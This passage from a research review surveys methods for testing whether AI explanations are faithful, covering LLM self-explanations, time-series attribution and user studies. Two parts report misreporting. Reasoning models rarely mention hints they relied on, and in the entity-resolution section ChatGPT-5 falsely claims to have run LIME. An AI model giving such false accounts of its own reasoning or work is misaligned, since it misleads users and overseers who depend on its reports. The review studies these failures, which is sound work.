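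In a different test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In work that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, reasoning models mentioned hints they demonstrably relied on in fewer than 20% of cases. The two kinds of test can disagree, because an answer may depend on every written step and also on a hint that no step mentions. One proposed remedy is to have the model translate the problem into formal notation, which an ordinary program then solves. The steps from the formula to the answer are then faithful by construction, but the translation still needs an explanation.

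Free-text explanations need their own metrics. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* tests several on models with edited knowledge and recommends comparisons that use natural text, such as paraphrases. Its results depend on whether the edits carry over to other wordings and to the model's reasoning.

### Asking the model for the scores

Asking the language model itself for an attribution takes less computation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared such self-explanations with ordinary attributions on a task in which the model decides whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 are different cameras, so the model numbers should get high attribution scores.

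Teofili and colleagues tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets, three of them new so that the models could not have seen them in training. Each model gave its prediction and its feature scores in the same reply, using a plain prompt, a prompt for reasoning steps or a prompt with ten worked examples. They compared these scores with those from LEMON, which is based on LIME, and CERTA, which copies values from other records until the prediction changes. They then removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest scores, and measured the area under the curve of F1 scores, where a smaller area is better.

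| | Self-explanations | LEMON, CERTA and hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fields, such as the product name | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Single words | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |

Every comparison between a self-explanation and one of the other methods was statistically significant. LEMON and CERTA had an advantage because, like the test, they alter features and observe the prediction, but the self-explanations had problems that don't depend on this test. The correlation between rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Scores for whole fields often had almost no correlation with the average scores of the words in them.

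The models also proposed changes that should flip their own predictions, and changes to whole fields did so 63% to 81% of the time. CERTA's changes always worked, but only because it keeps changing values until the prediction flips. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, harrymayne1's summary of a 2025 conference paper, likewise reports that language models can't reliably describe when they would have decided differently.

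Teofili and colleagues then asked each model how it had computed its scores, and collected 20 replies per model. Claude described a rule of thumb that gives positive scores to fields that differ and negative scores to fields that match, and stated that it had not run a formal method. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, though in some replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". The claim was false, because LIME needs many runs of the model on altered inputs and these scores came from a single reply. Llama named a different procedure almost every time. These accounts are also self-explanations, so Claude's more modest account is not evidence that it followed the rule it described.

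Claude's scores seemed much more faithful for correct predictions than for wrong ones, with a gap of about 0.47 under the plain prompt. Teofili and colleagues suspect that the model makes up reasons after the fact when a case is hard. The metric could also explain the gap. F1 normally compares predictions with the true labels, so removing the features that caused a wrong prediction may correct it, which raises F1 and makes a faithful explanation look unfaithful.

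Self-explanations take almost no computation, while methods such as CERTA must query the model many times for each prediction. The hybrid method, Ellmer, uses the models' own scores to make a shortlist. It collects the top features from all three prompts, keeps those that occur most often, and runs LEMON or CERTA only on those. On average, its faithfulness score was within 0.01 of CERTA's. Ellmer reduces computation by up to a factor of ten according to the paper's abstract, and by a factor of between ten and a hundred according to its cost analysis. The shortlist doesn't have to be faithful for Ellmer to work, but if a feature is not among the top features from any of the three prompts, Ellmer may never test it.

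## Experiments on time series

Neighbouring readings in a time series overlap, and there is no neutral value. Hiding a reading can also add a spike, and the evidence for a prediction may lie in the frequency of a vibration or in the delay between a rise in a machine's load and a rise in its temperature. Anyone can see whether a heat map covers the bird in a photograph, but heat maps over time series are hard to interpret even for experts (Schlegel and Keim, 2021, *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*).

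### Hiding part of a short series

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when two neighbouring hourly readings differ by more than 5, and the readings are 10, 10, 10, 10, 16, 16, 16, 16. The step from 10 to 16 triggers the alarm, so a good attribution highlights readings 4 and 5. A tester replaces these two readings and checks the largest remaining jump, then does the same with readings 2 and 3, which have nothing to do with the alarm.

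| Replacement | Readings 4 and 5 replaced | Largest jump | Readings 2 and 3 replaced | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 10, 0, 0, 10, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 10 |
| Mean of the series | 10, 10, 10, 13, 13, 16, 16, 16 | 3 | 10, 13, 13, 10, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 6 |
| Straight line between the neighbours | 10, 10, 10, 12, 14, 16, 16, 16 | 2 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 6 |

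Replacing the readings with zero makes the jump bigger, so the alarm stays on and the correct attribution seems to fail. Replacing them with the mean or a straight-line interpolation removes the jump and turns off the alarm. But if the readings had risen steadily from 10 to 17, interpolation would have put back exactly the values it was supposed to remove.

Many public datasets are standardized so that each series has a mean of zero. Replacing readings with zero is then the same as replacing them with the series mean, so two tests that look different in a paper give the same result.

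### Tests carried over from images

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues, 2019) adapted removal tests from images to time-series classifiers. The tests set highly ranked readings to zero or inverted them, and also changed whole stretches by reversing the order of the readings or replacing them with their mean. Reversal destroys a shape such as a sudden rise followed by a slow decline. It does little to a steady vibration, because 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes −1, 1, −1, 1, which has the same frequency. A network that recognizes the frequency may therefore hardly react, even if the attribution is good. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020), states that zeros often bias the data in ways that can help the classifier.

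Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, compared seven attribution methods using 16 ways of replacing values. They replaced up to three-quarters of each series and counted how many predictions changed. On FordA, a dataset of 3,601 sensor recordings in two classes, occlusion did best when zeros replaced single readings, with 2,029 changed predictions. The gradient did best when extremely low values replaced whole stretches, with 2,088. Schlegel and Keim concluded that testing with one kind of replacement isn't enough to choose a method.

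In the same tables, the six methods other than occlusion changed between 1,743 and 1,746 predictions on FordA for all nine ways of replacing single readings. On FordB, a similar dataset of 3,636 recordings, they changed 1,777 in nearly every case. The smaller classes in FordA and FordB contain about 1,754 and 1,774 series, respectively. The most likely explanation is that the networks put almost every damaged series into the same class, no matter which readings the attribution had selected. If so, the number of changed predictions mostly measures the size of a class. Schlegel and Keim suspected something similar on FordB, where the network seemed to have learned a range of values for one class and to assign everything else to the other.

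### Planted signals in fifty channels

The best-known benchmark from this early period uses artificial data in which the cells that determine the class are known. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 datasets, most of them with 50 channels and 50 time steps. They filled the grid with random series, then raised the values in a chosen block for one class and lowered them for the other. Because they knew the random process, they could replace removed cells with new samples from it and avoid out-of-distribution inputs. They tested ten attribution methods and a random ranking on four kinds of network.

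The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every channel in them. In many cases they were little better than the random ranking. A steep fall in accuracy after removal did not indicate a good map, since the methods with the steepest falls mostly had the lowest precision (the share of highlighted cells that carry the signal) and recall (the share of signal cells that the method highlights). The maps were much clearer when the series had only one channel, or when an image network processed the whole grid as a picture.

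As with other planted answers, low recall doesn't necessarily mean the attribution is wrong. In some of the datasets, the signal filled more than 35% of the cells, and a network may need far fewer.

Ismail and colleagues proposed a fix that works with any attribution method. It masks one time step at a time and records how much the whole attribution map changes. For the steps that cause large changes, it then masks one channel at a time and multiplies the change for each channel by the change for the time step. When the fix was applied to gradient attributions, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.33 to 0.40 on one dataset and from 0.23 to 0.34 on another. The method must compute a new map for every mask, up to 2,550 for a 50-by-50 grid. *WinTSR* (2024) later adapted the idea to newer networks and to regression.

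### Masks fitted to a prediction

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, took a different route. Their method, Dynamask, gives each reading $x_{t,i}$ (channel $i$ at time $t$) a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1, and blends the reading with a replacement made from its neighbours:

$$x'_{t,i}=m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}+(1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i},\qquad \mu_{t,i}=\frac{1}{2W+1}\sum_{s=t-W}^{t+W}x_{s,i}$$

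An optimizer then adjusts the mask to change the prediction as little as possible while keeping mask values near 1 for only a chosen share of the readings. The resulting mask is the attribution. This optimization resembles a search for a sufficient set of readings.

In the alarm example with $W=1$, hiding readings 4 and 5 turns them into 12 and 14, just as the straight line did, and the alarm stops. The mask therefore has to keep at least one of them. Moving averages work well for hiding sudden changes like this, but poorly for hiding a constant level. If a patient has had a temperature of 39 °C all day, the average of any reading's neighbours is also 39 °C. Hiding the readings changes nothing, so the mask need not highlight them even if the model relies on the fever. Crabbé and van der Schaar allow other replacements, which makes the choice explicit but doesn't determine which one to use.

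Later methods of this type include Extrmask, ContraLSP, TimeX and TimeX++. The last two train a separate network to produce the masks.

### Scaling down only part of the series

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) argues that researchers had underrated integrated gradients because of how they tested it. Suppose hiding reading A lowers the predicted probability by 0.3, hiding B raises it by 0.3, and hiding C or D lowers it by 0.1 each. Hiding A and B together changes nothing, while hiding C and D together lowers the probability by 0.2. A test that compares only the predictions before and after hiding both readings therefore gives a higher score to the ranking that puts C and D first, even though A and B each affect the prediction more.

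Their metric, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), hides the readings one by one and adds up the size of every change:

$$\text{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\big\|_1$$

Here $F$ gives the probabilities of all classes and $x_k$ is the series with the top $k$ readings hidden. If only one class is counted, A and B now score 0.6, and C and D score 0.2. Signs have a large effect in practice. On MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records, hiding the top 10% of readings by the absolute value of integrated gradients left 97.4% of predictions unchanged. Ranking the readings by signed values instead left 85.5% unchanged, which made integrated gradients look better than any of the masks in that comparison.

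They also changed integrated gradients itself. With a zero baseline, the ordinary path shrinks all readings together, so it never shows what happens when one stretch of the series changes relative to another. TIMING leaves randomly chosen segments at their original values. If $M$ marks the readings to be scaled, the path and the scores are

$$z(\alpha)=\alpha\,(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x,\qquad \phi_i=x_i\;\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(z(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\ \Big|\ M_i=1\right]$$

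For the earlier function $(x_1-x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$, the squared difference between two readings, integrated gradients gives both readings a score of 0. If TIMING scales $x_1$ alone from 0 to 1, the output goes from 1 to 0 and $x_1$ scores −1. If it scales both, $x_1$ scores 0. When the two cases are equally likely, each reading scores −0.5, which correctly shows that each one helps keep the difference at zero. The method does not satisfy completeness, because the scores add up to −1 although the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input.

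The table compares four methods on MIMIC-III and on Switch-Feature, an artificial dataset with planted answers. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | CPD, 50 readings (MIMIC-III) | Comprehensiveness × 100 (MIMIC-III) | Precision (Switch-Feature) | Recall (Switch-Feature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 23.4 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
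| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 12.7 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

TIMING ranks first on CPD, the metric introduced with it, and the learned masks rank first on every other metric. TIMING's lead over integrated gradients on MIMIC-III is about one standard error, though it was much larger on some other datasets. The argument about cancelling signs is sound, but it doesn't show that CPD is a valid metric, because CPD counts every swing in the prediction, including those that come from zero-filled gaps. Jang and colleagues also warn that a method could inflate its CPD score by alternating between readings that support and oppose the prediction.

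Other recent methods change the unit of explanation. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values for stretches of time in groups of related channels. It did well on planted patterns, but the paper includes the caveat that these patterns have the same group-and-segment structure as the method. *TimeSAE* (2026) switches off learned components instead of removing readings. This might suit a signal that lies in a frequency, which no single reading contains.

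### One class passes and the other fails

The suspicious counts on FordA and FordB suggest that a removal test can work for one class only. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, investigated this with four public datasets, two networks, five attribution methods and six replacements, plus a range of constants from −2 to 2. They explained up to 300 test series per class. Their metric, the degradation score, compares two orders of removal:

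$$\text{DS}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{least}}-q_i^{\text{most}}\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of the predicted class after $i$ steps of removal, starting with either the least or the most relevant readings. Each step replaced 2% of the series, up to a total of 50%. A score of 0 means the order made no difference.

To penalize uneven results in a two-class problem, they subtract half the gap between the class averages $a$ and $b$ from the overall mean. With equally large classes, this has a simple meaning, because

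$$\frac{a+b}{2}-\frac{|a-b|}{2}=\min(a,b)$$

The adjusted score is just the score of the worse class, and the better class's score follows from the mean. These are the results for FordA with zero as the replacement and InceptionTime, a convolutional network:

| Method | Mean score | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.35 |
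| Gradient SHAP | 0.149 | 0.000 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | −0.096 | −0.197 | 0.01 |

Occlusion's fairly good average comes entirely from one class. For the other class, hiding the most relevant readings had no more effect than hiding the least relevant. The replacements with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes.

Baer and colleagues suspect that networks learn to associate some replacement values with a class. The alarm monitor behaves this way, since replacing values with zeros sets off an alarm in a calm series but doesn't stop an existing alarm, so only calm series can change class. Other constants helped a little. With occlusion on FordB, a constant of 0.5 raised the worse class's score from 0.015 to 0.039, still close to zero.

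Unequal class sizes would make the problem worse. If the classes score 0.41 and 0, a test set with 90% of its series in the better class averages 0.37, and one with 10% in that class averages 0.04, even though the network and the attributions are the same. Reporting each class separately would reveal this and requires no extra experiments.

### Checking removal tests against planted features

A gap between classes may come from the metric or from attributions that really are worse for one class. To find out which, the same team ran a second study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). They generated series of 150 noisy readings and added one feature to each at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, the feature was twice as strong in class 1 as in class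 0. In the other four, it was twice as long, 60 readings instead of 30. Each dataset had 1,000 training series and 300 test series.

They scored gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion in two ways. One was the degradation score, with zeros or random noise as the replacement. The other measured how well high scores picked out the planted window, using the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), rescaled to allow for the window's length:

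$$\text{AUC-PR}'=\frac{\text{AUC-PR}-p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of the series that the window covers. A random map scores about 0. With a window of 60 readings, $p$ is 0.4, so a raw area of 0.7 becomes 0.5.

The attributions matched the planted windows better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but their degradation scores were better for class 0 in six. For individual series, the average correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. A developer who had only the degradation score would often have been wrong about which class had the better-placed attributions.

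This is good evidence that the two measures aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the removal test is the faulty one. When the classes differ only in the length of a pulse, a network can recognize the short pulse by the quiet readings next to it. Those readings lie outside the planted window, so a faithful attribution that highlights them scores lower. This could partly explain why class 0 did worse against the planted answer. For level shifts, Baer and colleagues suggest that the attributions concentrate on the points where the level changes, which make up little of the window. The experiments establish that a difference in strength or length is enough to produce the effect, but they don't explain why the removal test so often favours the weaker or shorter feature.

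### Thirty sales series out of 174,685

Retailers use forecasts to decide how much to order, and a wrong explanation could lead them to override a good forecast. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) explains a network trained on 174,685 series, one for each product in each shop of an Ecuadorian grocery chain. The network reads 90 days of sales and promotions and predicts the next 16 days.

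The method starts with neutral input values and restores the real data one group at a time, for example the seasonal pattern, then the recent trend, then promotions. Each group's contribution is the change in the forecast when that group is restored, so the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the forecasts on the real and neutral inputs. The contributions depend on the order in which the groups are restored. Kechyn uses one fixed order, whereas the Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

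Kechyn tested the attributions with deletion and insertion on 30 randomly sampled series and measured the gap between the attribution's curve and that of a random ranking:

| Test | Average gap | Standard deviation across series | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The average gaps are clearly above zero and remained so across five random draws of the background data. But the spread is about as large as the average for deletion and much larger for insertion. If the gaps were normally distributed, the attribution would do worse than a random ranking on about 18% of the series under deletion and 27% under insertion. A shop manager sees the explanation for one product, and a significant average is weak evidence that this explanation is better than a random ranking. Kechyn also distinguishes between average and individual results.

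The tests may also have evaluated the SHAP scores that the paper uses for its daily charts instead of the group contributions, since they rank individual days and use background data for SHAP. The random ranking used as a control is easy to beat because recent days usually matter most in sales. Ranking the days from newest to oldest, without looking at the model, would have been a harder control to beat.

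### When the output is also a series

A 16-day forecast based on 90 days of sales has 1,440 possible attribution scores, one for each pair of input and output days. Most users want fewer scores, but combining them can destroy the pattern. Suppose a model predicts each day of next week by copying the same weekday from last week. For Monday's forecast, last Monday scores 1 and the other days score 0. Summed over the whole week's forecast, all seven days score 1, which no longer shows the weekly rule. Summing can also cancel out effects. If a promotion raises tomorrow's forecast by 10 and lowers next week's by 10 because customers have stocked up, it contributes nothing to the total.

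Dynamask avoids the cancellation by adding up squared changes over the output steps, but it still produces one mask for the whole forecast. *NVExplain* (2026) measures faithfulness separately for each step ahead. It replaces the most important past readings with the channel's average and divides the change in the forecast by the forecast. The division makes results comparable between large and small series, but it exaggerates effects when a forecast is near zero. The ranking of methods differed between datasets. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for time series, passed 99% of the tests on data from electricity transformers and 44% on flu data, where integrated gradients passed 76%.

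*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes checking each link between an input and an output. If an explanation omits the link from last Monday's sales to this Friday's forecast, changing only last Monday's sales should not change that forecast. In the weekly example, this check would recover the seven links exactly. It would still require choosing how much to change Monday's sales, and a large change to one day creates the same artificial jump as before.

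*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) generates series with four channels, 96 past steps and 24 future steps. Some channels contain a planted driver that affects the future. The test compares the explanation directly with this driver, so it needs no replacement values. However, the generator follows the assumptions of the method the paper introduces, so the benchmark may favour that method.

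## Experiments with people who read explanations

A removal test scores an attribution without involving a reader. Developers who choose a method by its faithfulness score usually assume that more faithful attributions help people understand the model better. This assumption has to be tested in experiments with people, because even if the score measures faithfulness correctly, people can overlook, misread or ignore an accurate heat map.

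### Predicting the model

In forward simulation, a person sees an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts what the model will output. If $h(x,e)$ is the answer for input $x$ and explanation $e$, the score is the share of answers that match the model:

$$\text{Simulation accuracy}=P\big[h(x,e)=f(x)\big]$$

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

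In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. If a bank's model refuses an applicant who would have repaid, the correct answer is "refused". In a test of joint human–AI accuracy, the person sees the model's output and makes the final decision, and the correct answer for the same applicant is to grant the loan. An experienced lender might do well on this second task without learning anything about the model.

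Questions about trust have no correct answer. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heat maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings record impressions, and the review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) warns that one method can rank above another in ratings but below it in measured performance.

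If the attribution scores satisfy completeness, however, a reader in a forward simulation experiment can recover the model's output by adding them up, without understanding the model.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 335 participants predict a classifier's decisions from five attributes, then fitted models of several reasoning strategies to their answers. Apart from those who seemed to answer at random, everyone who saw signed bars fitted the strategy of adding up the bars. When the bars showed only positive scores, strategies varied, and in 22% to 35% of sessions people seemed to ignore the bars. When the explanations were hidden during the test, participants could no longer rely on adding up the bars. Those who had trained with either kind of bar still did better than those who had never seen any, so they had learned something about the model.

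### Heat maps that are 100, 85, 70 and 55% correct

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly varied how correct the explanations were. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added across 30 points at a random position. The random walk itself had peaks and valleys of similar size, so neither general knowledge nor close inspection would reveal which one mattered. A simulated AI always gave the class of the added feature.

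The heat maps showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants couldn't read the answer off the colours. Baer and colleagues made a map less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways. At 70% correctness, the region covered 21 of the feature's 30 points and nine irrelevant neighbours. The researchers also added noise and smoothing at every correctness level to make the maps look like real attributions.

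The experiment randomly assigned 200 people to the four levels. Each person predicted 20 curves with feedback and then 20 without, and only the second set counted. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
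| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. For each comparison between groups, Baer and colleagues ran two one-sided tests. The first checks whether accuracy is lower with the less correct maps, and the second checks whether the data rule out a fall of 0.10 or more, equivalent to two extra mistakes in 20. Together, the tests can distinguish "no real difference" from "too few people to tell", which a single test can't do.

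| Comparison | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Lower? | Fall of 0.10 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 | Not shown (p = 0.059) | No (p = 0.206) |
| 100% to 70% | −0.146 | −0.222 to −0.070 | Yes (p = 0.0001) | No (p = 0.886) |
| 100% to 55% | −0.165 | −0.240 to −0.090 | Yes (p = 0.00002) | No (p = 0.956) |
| 85% to 70% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 | Yes (p = 0.006) | No (p = 0.267) |
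| 70% to 55% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 | Not shown (p = 0.232) | Yes (p = 0.001) |

The result for the step from 100% to 85% is inconclusive because both tests failed. The standard deviation at 100% was larger than the 0.173 that Baer and colleagues had planned for. If the true difference is 0.066, a study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Baer and colleagues infer a threshold between 100% and 70% because people's accuracy fell over that range and then stopped falling. But the mean accuracies fit a steady decline to chance equally well. The first two drops were about equal (0.066 and 0.081), and accuracy at 70% was already within 0.044 of chance, so a further drop of 0.10 would have put people below chance. The means therefore give no reason to think that readers tolerate small errors.

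The spread of individual scores is better evidence for a threshold. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, and many of the others stayed near chance. When the maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct maps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, instead of making everyone slightly worse.

Only 37 of the 200 people named localized peaks or valleys as the rule. At 100%, 12 of the 14 who named it scored 80% or more, but so did 11 others who described something else or no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the highlighted shape without being able to describe it. Another 23 people, across all four groups, described only the heat map, not the curve.

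Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group. Their ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the maps were fully correct, and mostly not at all otherwise. An earlier study of about 40 users, *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), found that confidence matched test scores for people who used SHAP but not for people who used LIME.

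This is the most direct evidence that correctness affects understanding, but "85% correct" refers to overlap with a planted region. This overlap can't be converted into a deletion or infidelity score, and in the earlier experiments on time series, overlap and removal tests often gave conflicting results. Every group saw a heat map, so the study can't show whether a 70% map is useless or misleading.

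### Earlier comparisons of real methods

Older studies gave people explanations from real attribution methods and checked whether the methods with better metric scores helped more. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people for three forward-simulation tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and heat maps, then predicted its output for seven new images without heat maps. A method's usefulness is its participants' accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, averaged over the three rounds. In the second round of the husky and wolf task, accuracy was 85.7% with Grad-CAM and 66.2% without explanations, a ratio of 1.29.

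| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map, made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

A heat map makes the husky classifier's reliance on the background easy to spot, but none of the methods helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map highlights a fox's ears, for example, people can't tell whether the ears' length, shape or colour mattered.

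Deletion scores were weakly and, if anything, negatively related to usefulness, and some of the most faithful methods by that measure were among the least useful. This doesn't show that faithfulness is harmful, because the comparison covers only six methods, which also differ in how cluttered their maps look. On the husky task, the simplest maps helped most.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured the joint accuracy of people and a classifier. They showed 320 lay people a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map or three similar training photographs. On a set of ImageNet photographs with many classifier mistakes and deliberately manipulated images, average accuracy was 72.4% with the confidence alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with the similar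 photographs. A control map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier, gave 72.1%. Eleven machine-learning researchers also did better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM, though that sample is very small.

Nguyen and colleagues then correlated people's accuracy with three heat map metrics. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most combinations of method and dataset had correlations close to zero. All three metrics compare the map with a box that people drew around the object, so they measure plausibility. This is a good reason not to choose a method by its overlap with such boxes, but it is not evidence about removal metrics.

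### Eight Shapley values in fraud detection

The audit in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to real work. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. Reviewers saw a model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Some reviews had no explanation. Reviewers decided whether each case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of any explanation.

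The attributions were Shapley values computed with eight replacements for missing features, and the display stayed the same. The last three columns are odds ratios, adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the reviewer's experience. The ratios for confidence and correct decisions are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average.

| Replacement for missing features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Correct decisions |
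|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform random values | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
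| Examples with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Reviewers found the two versions with the best insertion scores the least clear, and one of these also had the best deletion score. The version they found clearest tied for the worst insertion score. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared individual cases, no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Sparser attributions, which concentrate the scores on fewer features, were associated with lower confidence. The display may be partly responsible, because it always showed four bars, so people had just as much to read when one feature had nearly all the credit.

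No version reliably improved decisions, but the estimates are imprecise. For the clearest version, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers get 80% of cases right without explanations, that interval corresponds to about 76% to 87% with them.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, or relying too much on the machine, because confidence rose without a gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is a concern, but it doesn't show that people followed the model into more mistakes. The researchers estimated all the Shapley values with a small neural network to save time. For the conditional and counterfactual versions, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation only 63% and 53% of the time, respectively. These two versions raised confidence most, so people gained confidence from explanations that often showed the wrong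 top feature, even by their own definition.

### Showing the uncertainty of the scores

An interval around each attribution score might prevent some of this overconfidence. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) tested this idea in *Show or Suppress?*, where people accepted or rejected wines with the help of a model's quality score. Some of the wines' chemical measurements were uncertain, and the researchers calculated how much this could change each attribution. Their analysis covered 131 participants, who each judged 15 wines with each display they used.

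Adding the uncertainty to the bars slowed each decision from 15.3 seconds to 18.3. People made 12.0 correct decisions out of 15, compared with 12.6 with plain bars, but neither this difference nor the changes in trust and perceived helpfulness were significant. A second display shrank the attributions of uncertain measurements and shifted attribution to other features. People made 1.29 more correct decisions with it than with plain bars, and they trusted it more.

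Intervals may still be useful despite those results. Wang and colleagues chose wines for which the model's score was close to the truth, so trusting the model more always helped. An interval is most valuable when it makes people doubt a bad explanation, and this experiment included no bad explanations. The intervals also covered only measurement error, so the results may not apply to sampling error or retraining.

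Interviews showed how people used the uncertainty information. One participant believed that a wine's low "vinegar taint" should raise its score, but the attribution was −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1.0. She decided that the uncertainty allowed her to treat the attribution as positive, and raised her estimate by a full point. Other participants looked only at the worst case.

Readers can also misunderstand which uncertainty they are being shown. In the user study for *FINCH* (2025), a tool for showing how features interact, one participant thought the displayed uncertainty was the model's uncertainty about its prediction, even though all the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning. Some studies do show the model's uncertainty. *Why not both?* (2023), for example, combined SHAP explanations with the model's confidence. This tests whether people benefit from knowing that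 a prediction is doubtful, but it does not test whether they would benefit from knowing that the feature ranking is doubtful.

### When explanations make no difference

A null result can have at least three causes besides a small sample. The task may be too easy, because a good heat map adds little if people can judge a photograph by looking at it. It may also be too hard, for example if the difference between two foxes is too subtle for a heat map to help enough. Or the explanation may be the wrong type for the data. In a second study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, *Rules or Weights?* (2026), 340 people simulated models using linear weights or decision rules that described the whole model. Weights helped most with the wine data, and rules helped most with the mushroom data, where the relations were less linear.

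The display can fail too, as it may have for the 23 people who described only the colours of the heat map. The attribution itself may also be wrong, and the researchers usually wanted to find out whether it was.

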